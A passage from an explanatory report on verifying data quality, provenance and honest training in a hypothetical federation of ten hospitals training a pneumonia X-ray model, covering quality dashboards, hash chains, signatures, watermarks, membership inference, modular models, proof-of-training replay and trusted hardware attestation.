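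The program checks more than 900 parameters, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *PDUFA VII Sentinel System Report*. The comparison in step 5 measures a site against its own past, so it suits J, which has always been unusual and would raise no alarm. If C's carelessness began when it changed its labelling staff, the rise from 20% to 23% might raise one.

OHDSI, an international community of health data researchers, maintains another common format, called OMOP, and a free program called the Data Quality Dashboard. The program runs more than 3,000 checks to test whether the data follow the format, whether values are present and whether they are believable. For each check, it calculates the share of records that fail and compares this with a threshold. DARWIN EU's *Quality Control* gives examples from the European medicines regulators' network, such as a patient recorded with a diagnosis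 that only the other sex can have.

*Using the Data Quality Dashboard to Improve the EHDEN Network* (2021) reports that 15 organisations in ten European countries used the dashboard while converting their records, and that all of them improved their results between their first and last runs, typically 90 days apart. Format checks improved most, with one type going from 66.7% passing to at least 96.5%. The pass rate for the check that events fall within a patient's lifetime rose from 70.5% to 92%. At one organisation, every patient with a date of death also had visits recorded after it. The staff traced this to a fault in their electronic record system and corrected it there.

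A higher pass rate does not always mean better records. Some organisations simply dropped patients who had no recorded year of birth. The fifteen organisations may also have tried harder than most, since they had volunteered for a funded project and had experts to help them.

C would pass nearly all of these checks, since "pneumonia" is a valid label, it is present, and any patient might have the disease. Razzaghi and Bailey (2026), in *Beyond Missingness*, observe that network-wide checks tend to focus on structure and impossible events, and recommend adding checks designed for a particular study's needs.

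PEDSnet, a network of US children's hospitals, has checks that come closer to this. *A multifaceted approach to advancing data quality and fitness standards* (Razzaghi, 2025) describes about 350 of them, which can run at each hospital and return only counts. One compares flu tests with flu diagnoses. The company could similarly ask what share of the patients labelled "pneumonia" received antibiotics. Suppose 95% of patients with pneumonia receive them, and 20% of other patients do. At a hospital with correct labels, the share would be 95%. At C, where 320 of the 1,840 labels are wrong, it would be 82%.

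This check can separate C from J because it compares a label with another fact about the same patient. But J's share will also be low if J treats many young children with viral pneumonia, who may not need antibiotics. And if a hospital derives its labels from its treatment records, the labels and records will agree whether or not the labels are right.

Applying one quality threshold to every site can exclude most of the data from some of them. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* applied a 30% completeness rule to intensive care records. The rule excluded 9.7% of the episodes in one database and 86.7% in another, which had automated readings every two to five minutes. The databases differed greatly in how staff and machines recorded care. In PEDSnet, the hospital investigates each failed check, and the network documents whether the cause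 is a fixable problem or a characteristic of the site. The recording differences between the intensive care databases would belong in the second category.

All these checks also rely on the site's honesty, because the site runs the program. C has nothing to hide and would return true figures. G could run the program on its original records and train on the altered ones, or edit the results before sending them. The networks' good results are therefore evidence that the checks work at careless sites that want to improve, but little evidence that they work at dishonest ones.

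### Finding duplicates without sharing records

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items their lists share without showing each other the rest. In a federation, it restores a little of the lost ability to compare sources.

In one common version, each hospital turns the identification number of every X-ray examination into a number within a fixed range. Each hospital also picks a secret exponent. With toy numbers, suppose D and E both hold an X-ray that becomes 4, D's secret is 3 and E's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

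1. D raises 4 to the power 3, gets 64, and sends E the remainder, 18.
2. E raises 18 to its own power, 5, and gets the remainder 3.
3. E raises its own 4 to the power 5 and sends D the remainder, 12.
4. D raises 12 to the power 3 and also gets 3.

The results match because the two powers can be applied in either order. If E's X-ray had become 9, the final remainder would have been 6, and the hospitals would know the images were different. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work back to a secret exponent, so neither hospital can read the other's unmatched items.

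The European Union paper mentions this method as a way to compare datasets, on the reasoning that similarity gives assurance of quality. For the ten hospitals, overlap is more likely to be a fault. A patient who moved from hospital D to hospital E may be counted twice. Worse, the same X-ray may be in both D's training images and E's test images, which would make the model look better than it is.

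The method finds only exact matches, so it would find none if E gave its examinations new numbers when it removed patients' names. D also learns from a match that its patient went to E, and a dishonest hospital could add guessed numbers to its list to find out where someone had been treated. Some versions reduce this privacy risk by revealing only how many items match.

Private set intersection cannot be used to check J's data at all, and it can be used to check C's labels only where another hospital has the same images. If D held 100 of C's X-rays with correct labels, the two hospitals could agree to compare their labels and would expect to find about five conflicts.

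### Second opinions on labels

Researchers have also tried to use the model itself to find wrong labels. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) says that ensuring clean labels at every site is nearly impossible, because good annotation is expensive and sites have little incentive to pay for it.

The usual approach is for the site to discard images on which the model has a large error, on the assumption that wrong labels produce large errors. According to *FedRG* (2026), this is unreliable for two reasons. A large model eventually memorises wrong labels, so its error on them becomes small and the site keeps those images. Difficult but correctly labelled images often keep producing large errors, so the site discards them. In the hospital case, C would keep its mistakes and J would lose some of its most useful images.

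Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, address memorisation by judging each label with models that never trained on it. Each site then weights each label by how far it can be trusted, given the site's own mix of classes and pattern of errors, and the final model trains on all the original labels with those weights. The method beat the strongest of fifteen alternatives by 2.8 to 6.2 points on sets of everyday photographs and CT scans of brain haemorrhage. The errors in the CT labels were artificial, so it is less clear how well the method would work on a radiology department's real mistakes.

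*FedSIR* (2026) first identifies clean sites from the structure of the features that the model extracts from their images, then uses those sites to infer corrected labels for the others. If J's older scanners gave its images an unusual structure, the method could class J as a noisy site and replace J's correct labels with wrong ones.

The safer course is to use the model to choose which images a person should look at again. Suppose that a model trained on other images is right 90% of the time at C and 75% of the time at J, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the hospitals' mistakes:

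| | C | J |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong labels the model disputes | 360 | 0 |
| Correct labels the model disputes | 760 | 1,250 |
| Share of all labels disputed | 14% | 25% |
| Share of disputed labels that are wrong | 32% | 0% |

J has a much larger share of disputed labels than C, but C looks worse once a radiologist has read the disputed images. C's radiologists would read 1,120 images instead of 8,000 and find 360 of the 400 errors. The company would still have to trust the hospitals to do the reading and report the results truthfully.

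### Faults in real federations

Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, describe a federation of 71 sites on six continents that trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on scans from 6,314 patients. Bad reference outlines at some sites harmed the shared model. The team noticed because the model's average score on the sites' own validation images suffered, and corrected the faults during training. Pati and colleagues also mention training time lost to problems they had not yet identified. They do not report how much these faults reduced the model's accuracy.

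The team found smaller faults only after training, when it looked for sites with unusually low scores. One was Site 48, which had 46 patients, 0.7% of the total. Its scores were far below the federation's average and unstable from round to round. The shared model kept improving, and the team saw no sign that Site 48 had harmed it, probably because the site was so small. Pati and colleagues say it is unknown how much better the model would have been without the bad outlines or with corrected ones. The company can take only limited reassurance from Site 48, because C has 8% of the images in its federation.

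A low score at one site does not prove that its data are bad. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, sent tumour-outlining models to 32 institutions for testing. The models did well on average but worse at some institutions, and Zenk and colleagues suspect that models may need adapting to each place. A model that has not been adapted to a site could therefore score low there even if the data are good. At Site 48, the team also had a small sample of cases that the site had shared, and those contained similar errors.

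In the German lung project, too, some invalid samples got past the automatic checks. The researchers noticed them only because the model did worse at particular hospitals, and someone then had to inspect the data by hand.

That project also comes closest to measuring how much inconsistent labels harm a model. Bujotzek and colleagues scored the overlap between the model's outlines and the readers' from 0 to 1. Their best method, which blended the shared model with each hospital's own, scored 0.47 across the three hospitals that drew outlines by hand, 0.41 across the three that corrected outlines made by software, and 0.44 with all six training together. Doubling the number of hospitals therefore brought no clear gain on this measure, and Bujotzek and colleagues warn that adding sites at random can make a model worse. But the uncertainty ranges overlap and the hospitals also differed in their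 scanners, so the figures do not isolate the effect of labelling.

Bujotzek and colleagues blame the inconsistent outlines on specifications that were not detailed enough. The brain tumour team had given its sites a long annotation protocol with pictures of common errors, and 96% of the sites that trained the model called the documentation essential. Site 48 shows that a protocol would not have stopped every fault, but the company can write one before the first round without seeing any images.

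## Recording where the data came from and what was done to it

A hospital that follows the company's labelling protocol still needs a way to show, perhaps years later, which images it labelled, how it labelled them, and where they came from. Lineage is the record of every step between a dataset's origin and the model trained on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats provenance as a broader term that includes lineage, along with the data's origin, collector, purpose, ownership, usage rights and trustworthiness. For a model trained on web pages, lineage covers which pages the developer used, while provenance also covers whether the developer obtained them lawfully.

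Data can have a complete record of its origin and processing and still be wrongly labelled. A data record is authentic if it is what its source issued, and true if it is correct. C's 400 false labels are authentic, because C's own staff assigned them and nobody has changed them since. G's altered records are not authentic. J's records look odd but are authentic and true. A clerk who correctly retypes a lost report produces a true record that isn't authentic. Most of the tools below test authenticity.

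### A lineage record for hospital A

Suppose that A starts with 42,600 chest X-rays from its archive and ends up with the 40,000 it trains on. Its record might look like this:

| Entry | What A records | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 42,600 X-rays taken on four scanners between 2019 and 2024 | Scanner and archive logs |
| Original purpose | Diagnosis | The referral for each X-ray |
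| Legal basis | The ground in data protection law for using each patient's images in training | A's written legal assessment |
| Labelling | One radiologist read each image without seeing the model's flag | Reading logs with names and times |
| Cleaning | A program cropped the borders and removed patients' names | The program, which an inspector can rerun |
| Exclusions | 1,100 duplicates, 900 blurred images, 600 images of patients who objected | The excluded images, if A keeps a list |
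| Version | Version 1, then version 2 with 120 labels corrected | A hash of each version |
| Training | Version 1 in rounds 1 to 30, version 2 in rounds 31 to 60 | The company's log of updates |

The company needs a record of both versions because the 120 wrong labels influenced the first 30 rounds, and correcting them later did not undo that.

The entries on purpose and legal basis partly meet Article 10's duty on origin, and the GDPR makes them necessary anyway. A took the X-rays to diagnose patients, so training a model is a further use. According to Bürgler, a developer without consent will generally have to show that the further use is compatible with the original purpose. The developer cannot do this without knowing the original purpose, because compatibility depends partly on the link between the two purposes. It also depends on the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data,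 the possible effects on patients and the safeguards.

A should also record the legal basis for using each patient's data. Bürgler reports that the European Data Protection Board opposes switching from consent to another basis afterwards, because the organisation has to tell people the basis when it collects their data. If A relied on consent for some patients and a different basis for others, a withdrawal of consent affects only the first group, and A has to be able to identify the patients in that group.

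Researchers have proposed standard forms for such records. *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (2022) adapts FactSheets to federated learning. FactSheets are an existing format for recording facts about a model's performance, safety and lineage.

### Chained hashes

A can edit its own record, so the company needs a way to notice. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

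$$h_t = H(x_t \,\Vert\, h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is entry number $t$, $H$ is the hash function and the double bar means joining two pieces of text end to end. Suppose a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The entries 12, 45 and 30 give the hashes 12, 29 and 33. If A later changes the first entry to 13, the hashes become 13, 36 and 82. Anyone who wrote down the 33 can tell that an earlier entry has changed. It would be easy to find other entries that also end in 33 with the toy function, but this isn't feasible with a real one.

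The chain is useless if A holds the only copy, because A could change an entry and recalculate everything after it. A has to send each new hash to someone else, such as the company, as soon as it makes the entry.

Gu, Naraparaju and Zhao (2024), in *Enhancing Data Provenance and Model Transparency in Federated Learning Systems*, built an early version of this idea on an ordinary database. Each time a site finishes a pass through its data, the program stores the site's identifier, the round, the pass, the model's parameters at that moment and a hash that chains those parameters to the previous ones. An auditor can go back to any earlier state of a site's model, and can rerun the training to check that it produces the same hash.

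In a simulation on one machine, saving the full parameters roughly doubled the training time of an image model with 11 million parameters on two sets of small pictures. On a third set, where training was quick, the overhead was about 13.5-fold. Saving only the hashes added about 3% on the first two sets and 44% on the third. Doing this in parallel with training reduced those figures to 2% and 37%. With a model of 86 million parameters, the parallel version added between 1% and 6%.

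The amounts of storage differ even more. If ten hospitals each made one pass per round for 100 rounds, the smaller model's snapshots would take up about 44 GB and the hashes about 32 kB.

The chain covers the model's parameters and not the data, despite the paper's title. It would show how A's model changed in round 12, but not which X-rays changed it. The company could fix this by making the hash of A's dataset the first entry in the chain, though it would then need separate proof that A trained on the dataset with that hash. Gu and colleagues call the record tamper-proof, but each site in their design keeps its own database, so a dishonest site could rebuild its whole chain unless someone outside the site held a copy of a hash.

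### When the hash comes too late

Suppose G takes its X-rays during 2025, alters 500 records in January 2026, hashes all 5,000 in February and starts training in March. In December an auditor recalculates the hash and gets the same value. The match proves that nobody has changed the records since February, but it doesn't reveal the January alterations, because G made them before hashing.

An earlier hash would have covered more. If G's archive had sent an outside party a hash of each new record every night in 2025, 500 records would no longer match their hashes. Woisetschläger and colleagues call for integrity measures when a site collects the data, while it prepares them and immediately before training. An auditor with hashes from all three stages could see where the data changed and ask for the step in the lineage record that explains it.

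Nightly hashes would still leave G a few hours, and they would not help with C's labels, which were wrong when first entered.

### Signing at the source

The remaining gap closes further if the scanner itself vouches for the image. A digital signature works with two linked keys. The device signs data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this device signed exactly these data. Lee, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning*, use signatures in a federation with no coordinator, where a blockchain (a ledger that many parties keep in identical copies) combines the updates. Applied to a hospital, their design works as follows:

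1. A certificate authority, a body that vouches for devices, signs the scanner's public key.
2. The hospital proves to the blockchain that the scanner has a valid certificate, without revealing the key, and registers the scanner.
3. The scanner signs each batch of images as it produces them.
4. The hospital trains on the batch and produces a zero-knowledge proof of three facts: the signature is valid, the scanner is registered, and the update came from training on the signed batch.
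5. A program on the blockchain checks the proof and then accepts the update.

Lee and colleagues tested this with a very small neural network and readings from wearable sensors, each reduced to nine numbers. A batch of 40 readings took 159 seconds, against 149 seconds for an earlier system without the signature check. The check therefore adds little time to a proof that is already slow. At that speed, A would need about 44 hours for one pass through 40,000 X-rays, even if each were reduced to nine numbers.

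Signing would stop G from altering an image between the scanner and the training program, but G could still leave out signed images it did not like. A scanner can't sign a diagnosis, so G could still change labels unless each radiologist signed them too. Signatures would not catch the honest mistakes of C's radiologists.

Cropping an image or removing a patient's name invalidates the signature, so the proof would also have to cover the cleaning program. J's older scanners may be unable to sign images, and requiring a signature on every image would then exclude the honest hospital. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the certificate authority could certify devices that don't exist or refuse to certify ones that work.

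### Watermarks

A signature normally travels in a separate file, which is easily lost. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide the evidence of provenance in the image itself. A program combines the time, the place and a trusted reference server's identifier with the site's secret key to produce a 64-bit string. A neural network then spreads the string invisibly through the image. To check an image, the verifier extracts the string, looks up the claimed time and place with the reference servers, repeats the calculation with the key and compares the results.

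Generating the string took 0.01 milliseconds. When Liu and colleagues mixed 100 unmarked images into 1,000 marked ones, the system found all 100 and raised no false alarms. Training on marked images lowered a model's accuracy from 83.8% to 83.6% on one set of everyday pictures and from 96.3% to 96.1% on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues did not test X-rays, where a radiologist might object to any change in the pixels.

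The system did worse against an existing removal tool, which regenerates the image. At a 1% false alarm rate, detection fell from 100% to 2%. Liu and colleagues do not consider the removal fully successful, since people could still spot differences in the background. In a federation, however, the company never looks at the images, so it could not spot these differences.

G has its own key, so it could alter an image before watermarking it and would have no watermark to remove. Liu and colleagues say that a valid mark shows only that somebody with the key vouched for the time and place, and does not certify the image's content. They add that a thief could copy a valid mark from a leaked image onto another one. Watermarks are more useful to A, which could use them to show that an image circulating elsewhere came from its archive.

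### Whether local data make lineage simpler

Bürgler argues that federated learning makes data lineage simpler to trace because the data never leave their holder. Woisetschläger and colleagues go further, writing that keeping data local "removes the key challenge of monitoring data lineage". The European Union paper on federated learning seems to contradict this, since it warns that the coordinator may struggle to judge whether a source is credible.

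These claims are compatible because they concern different parties. If one of A's patients asks where her X-ray is and who has used it, A can answer that the image is still in the archive and that A trained on it in rounds 1 to 60. If A had sent the company a copy, A would have to ask the company, which might have passed the image to a labelling firm. Bürgler presents this as a help to patients who exercise their right to information under the GDPR.

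The company knows less about the data than it would if the data were pooled. Woisetschläger and colleagues acknowledge that a site can add preparation steps beyond those the coordinator requested. So although lineage is simpler for the hospital, the company gets no evidence from it unless the hospital shares its record and something supports that record.

A also doesn't know what happens to its update after sending it. Bürgler notes that updates and the finished model may still count as personal data if someone could identify people from them, but only the company knows where they went. A full lineage needs records from both A and the company. One way to link them is for both to record the hash of every update A sends.

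A would still have to trust the company's claim that A's update went into the model. *Membership Proof in Federated Learning via Cryptographic Accumulators* (Mazzocca, Mora and colleagues, 2024) gives sites a way to check. A program on a blockchain combines the updates and condenses the ones it used into one short value, called an accumulator. It also sends each site a matching proof for its update. A needs to store 96 bytes and can check in about 20 milliseconds that its update was included. The method cannot prove that an update was left out of the model, which A would want to know after withdrawing.

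### Testing for undeclared data

A lineage record covers only the data that a site admits to using. Suppose a clinic outside the federation once lent G 1,000 X-rays for another study and now suspects that G trained on them. The clinic could try membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as an attack on privacy. Models often respond differently to examples they have trained on, and Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to recognise the difference. They showed that this could work on models trained by commercial services, including models trained on hospital discharge records.

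Suppose the clinic's test flags 120 of its 1,000 images and catches 90% of the images a model has trained on. If the test also wrongly flags 5% of the images a model hasn't trained on, G probably used about 82 of the clinic's images. If it wrongly flags 12%, G may have used none, so the accusation depends on the false positive rate.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish the false positive rate of a membership inference test on a large commercial model. An investigator would have to train similar models without the disputed records and see how often the test still flagged them, but the investigator doesn't know the rest of the training data and could not afford the training.

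Testing other records that the model certainly never saw cannot reliably show the false positive rate for the disputed record. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that has not trained on the disputed record has a 50% chance of a low error on it, but always has a high error on the comparison records. The false positive rate would therefore be estimated as zero, when it is actually 50%.

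The argument is somewhat weaker for the ten hospitals, whose model is small enough to train again. The company could retrain it several times without G and run the clinic's test on the resulting models. But those models would also lack G's 5,000 images, some of which may resemble the clinic's. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference tests often flag records that are merely similar to training records, and they describe how the accused party could use this in court to discredit an auditor.

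Newer results on text are no more encouraging. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tested OLMo 2, an open language model, using a better reference for comparison than a real investigator is likely to have. The tests did better on short forum posts, but most long documents remained hard to identify, and the error rates were too high to support an individual accusation. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) instead tries to control the rate of false identifications across a set of records. That would suit the clinic's question about 1,000 images better than a judgement about any single image.

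The clinic would have had a much stronger case if it had prepared before lending the images. Zhang and colleagues recommend planting a random mark, known as a canary. The clinic could pick one of 1,000 possible marks at random and add it to its images. Later it would measure the model's error with each of the 1,000 marks and rank them. If the model never trained on the marked images, the chance that the true mark is among the $k$ lowest errors is at most

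$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible marks. A place in the lowest ten would therefore occur by luck at most 1% of the time. The calculation requires no knowledge of how G trained the model, because the clinic made the random choice itself.

If G cooperated, the clinic could use a cryptographic check instead. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects another company of training on its customer records. Both sides publish commitments to their data, and an auditor learns which training records appear in the bank's set without seeing any of them. The check adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds per record, or about 100 MB and 23 seconds for G's 5,000 images. Sharma built it for simple statistical models and notes that it uses two kinds of commitment to the training data but does not yet prove that both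 cover the same data. G could also leave the borrowed images out of its commitment, unless it had to prove that it trained only on the committed data.

### Models with a removable part for each owner

If the clinic proved its case, the company would want to remove the clinic's images from the model. Federated averaging makes this difficult because every round starts from a blend of all ten hospitals' parameters. Bürgler says that methods for making a model forget particular records usually need the training data or snapshots of each site's model throughout training, and that federated learning provides neither. With ten hospitals, though, the company could have the snapshots, since it receives every update and could keep them all. Even so, subtracting G's updates would not undo their effect on what the other nine hospitals learned afterwards.

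In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by never blending the parameters. They first trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on public text. Each data owner then takes a copy, freezes it and trains one additional module on its own data. The finished model contains all the modules, and a router chooses which of them process each word fragment. An owner's data affect only that owner's module, so deleting the module withdraws the data. When Shi and colleagues removed the module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

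This makes the lineage a simple list of modules, each with one owner and one dataset version, instead of a blend. It would also help the company investigate hospital C or G, because the company could run the model with and without that hospital's module.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of removal is thorough. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports on a related design, though one that trains all the modules in a single run. Attempts to recover a removed capability were about as successful as attempts on a model that had never trained on the data. Methods that edit a finished model to make it forget did not prevent recovery.

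FlexOlmo's guarantee has limits in practice. An optional step tunes the router on public texts that resemble each owner's private data, so an owner who withdraws could leave a faint trace unless the developer repeats the step. Anyone who copied a module before the withdrawal still has it and may be able to recover some of its training text. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried to extract the rest. This worked for 1.6% of the documents with a model trained only on that data, 0.7% with the combined model and 0.1% with a model that had not been trained on them.

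It is also unclear how well the design would suit the ten hospitals. The private datasets in the experiment covered subjects such as news, computer code and mathematics, which a router can tell apart. A's X-rays look much like B's, so the router would have little basis for choosing between their modules. *FlexMoRE* (2026) identifies the modules' memory requirements as the main obstacle to adding more owners, and proposes smaller modules.

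Withdrawal by a patient is harder to handle than withdrawal by a hospital. If one of A's patients withdraws consent, deleting A's module would discard the contribution of 40,000 images to remove one person's. A could instead retrain its module without that patient's images, and the other hospitals would not need to take part.

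## Proving that a site trained on the data it declared

Hospital A can send the company a hash of its 40,000 images and then train on something else. The hash fixes the dataset that A declared, but nothing yet links that dataset to A's updates. To make the link, A has to show that two equations hold for the same dataset:

$$c_k = \mathrm{Com}(D_k, r_k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_{t+1}^{k} = T(w_t, D_k, s)$$

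Here $c_k$ is the commitment to site $k$'s dataset $D_k$, and $r_k$ is the secret random number mixed into the commitment. $T$ is the agreed training program with all its settings, and $w_t$ is the shared model the company sent out. The seed $s$ determines every random choice in the program, such as the order of the images. Together the equations mean that this update came from running this program on this committed dataset.

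If the claim is true, G did not invent its update, skip half its images or swap images between rounds. G also could not have declared 20,000 images when it has 5,000, unless it committed to four copies of each, so the agreed program should reject duplicates.

The claim does not cover the quality of the data. The equations hold for C with its 400 wrong labels, for J with its unusual patients, and for G if it altered its records before committing to them, so all ten hospitals could offer valid proofs. Researchers generally set this problem aside. *ReplayAudit*, a system by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) for checking outsourced training, excludes from its scope harmful data that the trainer committed to in advance. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes an authentic dataset and describes the assumption as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training.

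A site can support its claim that it trained on the data it declared by letting someone repeat part of the training, by using hardware that signs a record of what ran, or by attaching a mathematical proof.

### Repeating part of the training

The most direct check is to rerun the training and see whether it produces the same update. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, argues that this is unworkable because developers will probably not reveal their data and a full rerun costs as much as the original. A pneumonia model is fairly cheap to train, so the main obstacle for the ten hospitals is access to the images.

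Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, reduced the cost and named the problem proof-of-training-data. The term covers any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every training example, joins the hashes to a random number and hashes the result. This gives the seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data.
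2. The developer trains the model and saves a copy of its parameters, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
3. The verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and recalculates the seed.
4. The verifier runs a cheap test on every stretch of training between two checkpoints.
5. The verifier retrains a few suspicious stretches and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

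The seed matters because a cheat who can choose the order of the data, or invent examples to suit the current parameters, can produce almost any model and still present a plausible training history. With the seed in step 1, changing one pixel of one image reshuffles the whole order. In a federation, the company already controls the starting parameters, and it could also choose the random number once the hospital has committed to its images.

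The low-compute test in step 4 works because neural networks briefly do unusually well on examples they have just seen. The verifier compares the model's error on a training example with its average error on examples it never saw. If the gap does not widen at the checkpoint just after the example's supposed use, the developer probably did not train on it then. Choi and colleagues tried this on a language model with 124 million parameters. Using 1% of the data, the seed check and this test together took 1.3% as much compute as the training. The two checks detected a training history spliced together from two runs, and fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by blending others.

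The test cannot find undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Retraining can find it, but only if the verifier picks the right stretch of training to rerun. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added in a few places would escape detection, so the method cannot yet detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They tested only language models, and say the test may need adapting for image models, such as the hospitals' model, that pass over a smaller dataset many times.

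Retraining never gives exactly the same result on different hardware, since chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the two results by the average distance that the parameters moved:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

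$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the developer's checkpoints before and after the stretch of training, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the result of the verifier's replay. The ratio is the distance between $W_i$ and $\hat{W}_i$ divided by their average distance from $W_{i-1}$. Suppose a single parameter starts at 0.50. If a hospital reports 0.60 and the replay gives 0.601, the ratio is about 0.01. If site G reports 0.20 and a replay on its declared images gives 0.58, the ratio is 2, which is too large for rounding differences to explain.

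### How many steps to replay

An auditor who replays only some steps will catch a cheat only some of the time. The site must first seal its records, so that it cannot tidy them up once it knows which steps the auditor has chosen. If $b$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor replays $m$ at random, the chance of hitting at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-b}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}$$

With 200 steps and ten replays, Xia and colleagues put this at 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten.

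Repeated cheating is much riskier than cheating once. G takes 100 steps per round. If it falsifies one step and the auditor replays ten, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching it. If G does this in each of 60 rounds, the chance that it is caught at least once is 99.8%. A single false step will usually go unnoticed, so the penalty in the hospitals' contract has to be large enough to deter it.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of finding false steps by focusing the audit on steps where the reported error or the size of the change looked unusual. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the auditor's time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. When the trainer skipped updates, few of the skipped steps looked unusual, and in one setting the audit took 38% longer than random sampling.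 Xia and colleagues also used the locations of the false steps to set the number of replays, and a real auditor would not know those locations.

### Who may see the images

Choi and colleagues assume that the developer trusts the verifier with its data. The company cannot be the verifier in the hospital case, because the images may not leave the hospitals. One alternative they suggest is a computer with no network connection that both sides trust. The verifier would hold only hashes, and the full data would exist only on that machine. If the machine were inside hospital A, no image would leave the building.

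They also suggest that the developer could rerun a chosen stretch of training itself, saving checkpoints closer together, and repeat this until little remains for the verifier to check. This saves the verifier computing time, but an independent party still has to run the last few steps on real data.

Each step uses 50 images, so an auditor who replays ten of G's steps needs only 500 of its 5,000 images. If G builds its commitment as a tree of hashes, it can show that those 500 belong to the committed set without revealing the rest. The auditor also needs the model's complete state before each step, including any running averages that the training program keeps. A notified body that already has a right to inspect the images could replay the steps during that inspection.

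*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces the visitor with a program that runs beside the training. The program records a fingerprint of the parameters before and after every step, hashes the data used and immediately replays randomly chosen steps. With the program running, training a language model with about 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long. The program signs its records with keys hidden in deliberately scrambled code, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate the program. This is a strong assumption about G, which controls the computer and has unlimited time to study the program.

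### Volunteers who check one another

Replay is much easier when the training data are public, as they are in projects that train language models on volunteers' machines. The difficulty there is the amount of work needed to check thousands of strangers.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accepts a stranger's work by default. The stranger commits to checkpoints and puts down a deposit, and a committee then replays randomly chosen parts of the work. The committee checks whether its gradients (the raw directions of change) differ from the stranger's by more than honest machines' gradients differ from each other. If they do, the stranger loses the deposit. If a machine saves €100 by skipping work and the committee catches one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed €1,000 for cheating to lose money on average.

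The checks added 14.3% computing overhead. In tests against an attacker who knew the rules, no attack got past OVIG, while an earlier replay method and a memorisation test each failed in at least one setting. The system needs an honest majority on the committee, and it doesn't keep the data private during a dispute, so it can't be used for X-rays.

Some projects split a model by layers, so that each machine passes intermediate results to the next and never computes a whole update. Having two machines do every job would provide a check, but 160 of 320 machines would then only repeat the others' work. *SENTINEL* (2026) instead monitors the values that pass between layers, and so trains twice as fast as it would with duplication. Training begins with one copy of the model on machines the project controls, to make sure that it is stable before the public joins.

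### What trusted hardware signs

Trusted hardware could give the company evidence from every round without anyone looking at the images. Ordinary attestation takes four steps:

1. A program starts inside the chip's sealed area, and the chip calculates a hash of the program's code.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key.
3. The company checks the signature with the chip's manufacturer.
4. The company compares the hash with that of the program it asked the hospital to run.

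*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2026) identifies two faults with this method in federated learning. The signature covers the program at the moment it starts, so it does not show which data the program used in a given training round. The keys are also usually kept in the sealed memory, so anyone who manages to read that memory can forge signatures.

One proposed answer is the exclave, a sealed area that protects a program from interference but keeps nothing secret from the machine's owner. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. This lack of secrecy doesn't harm a hospital, because the images are its own and it receives the shared model anyway.

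Each exclave signs a record that contains hashes of its code, its inputs and its output. With made-up two-character hashes, the records for A's part of round 12 might be:

| Program | Hashes of the inputs | Hash of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Archive images 7f | Training set 3a |
| Training | Shared model c1, training set 3a | Update e8 |
| Averaging, at the company | Update e8 and nine others | New shared model d4 |

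An auditor joins the records wherever an output matches an input. If A had trained on images that it never cleaned, its training record would contain some hash other than 3a. If A changed its dataset after round 11, the hash would change between rounds. The records also constrain the company, because leaving J's update out of the average would leave J's hash out of the last row. Guo and colleagues count five kinds of claim that an auditor can check in this way:

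- everyone ran the agreed code;
- nobody altered the data in transit;
- nobody skipped a step or dropped an update;
- the dataset stayed the same throughout training;
- the agreed cleaning program processed it.

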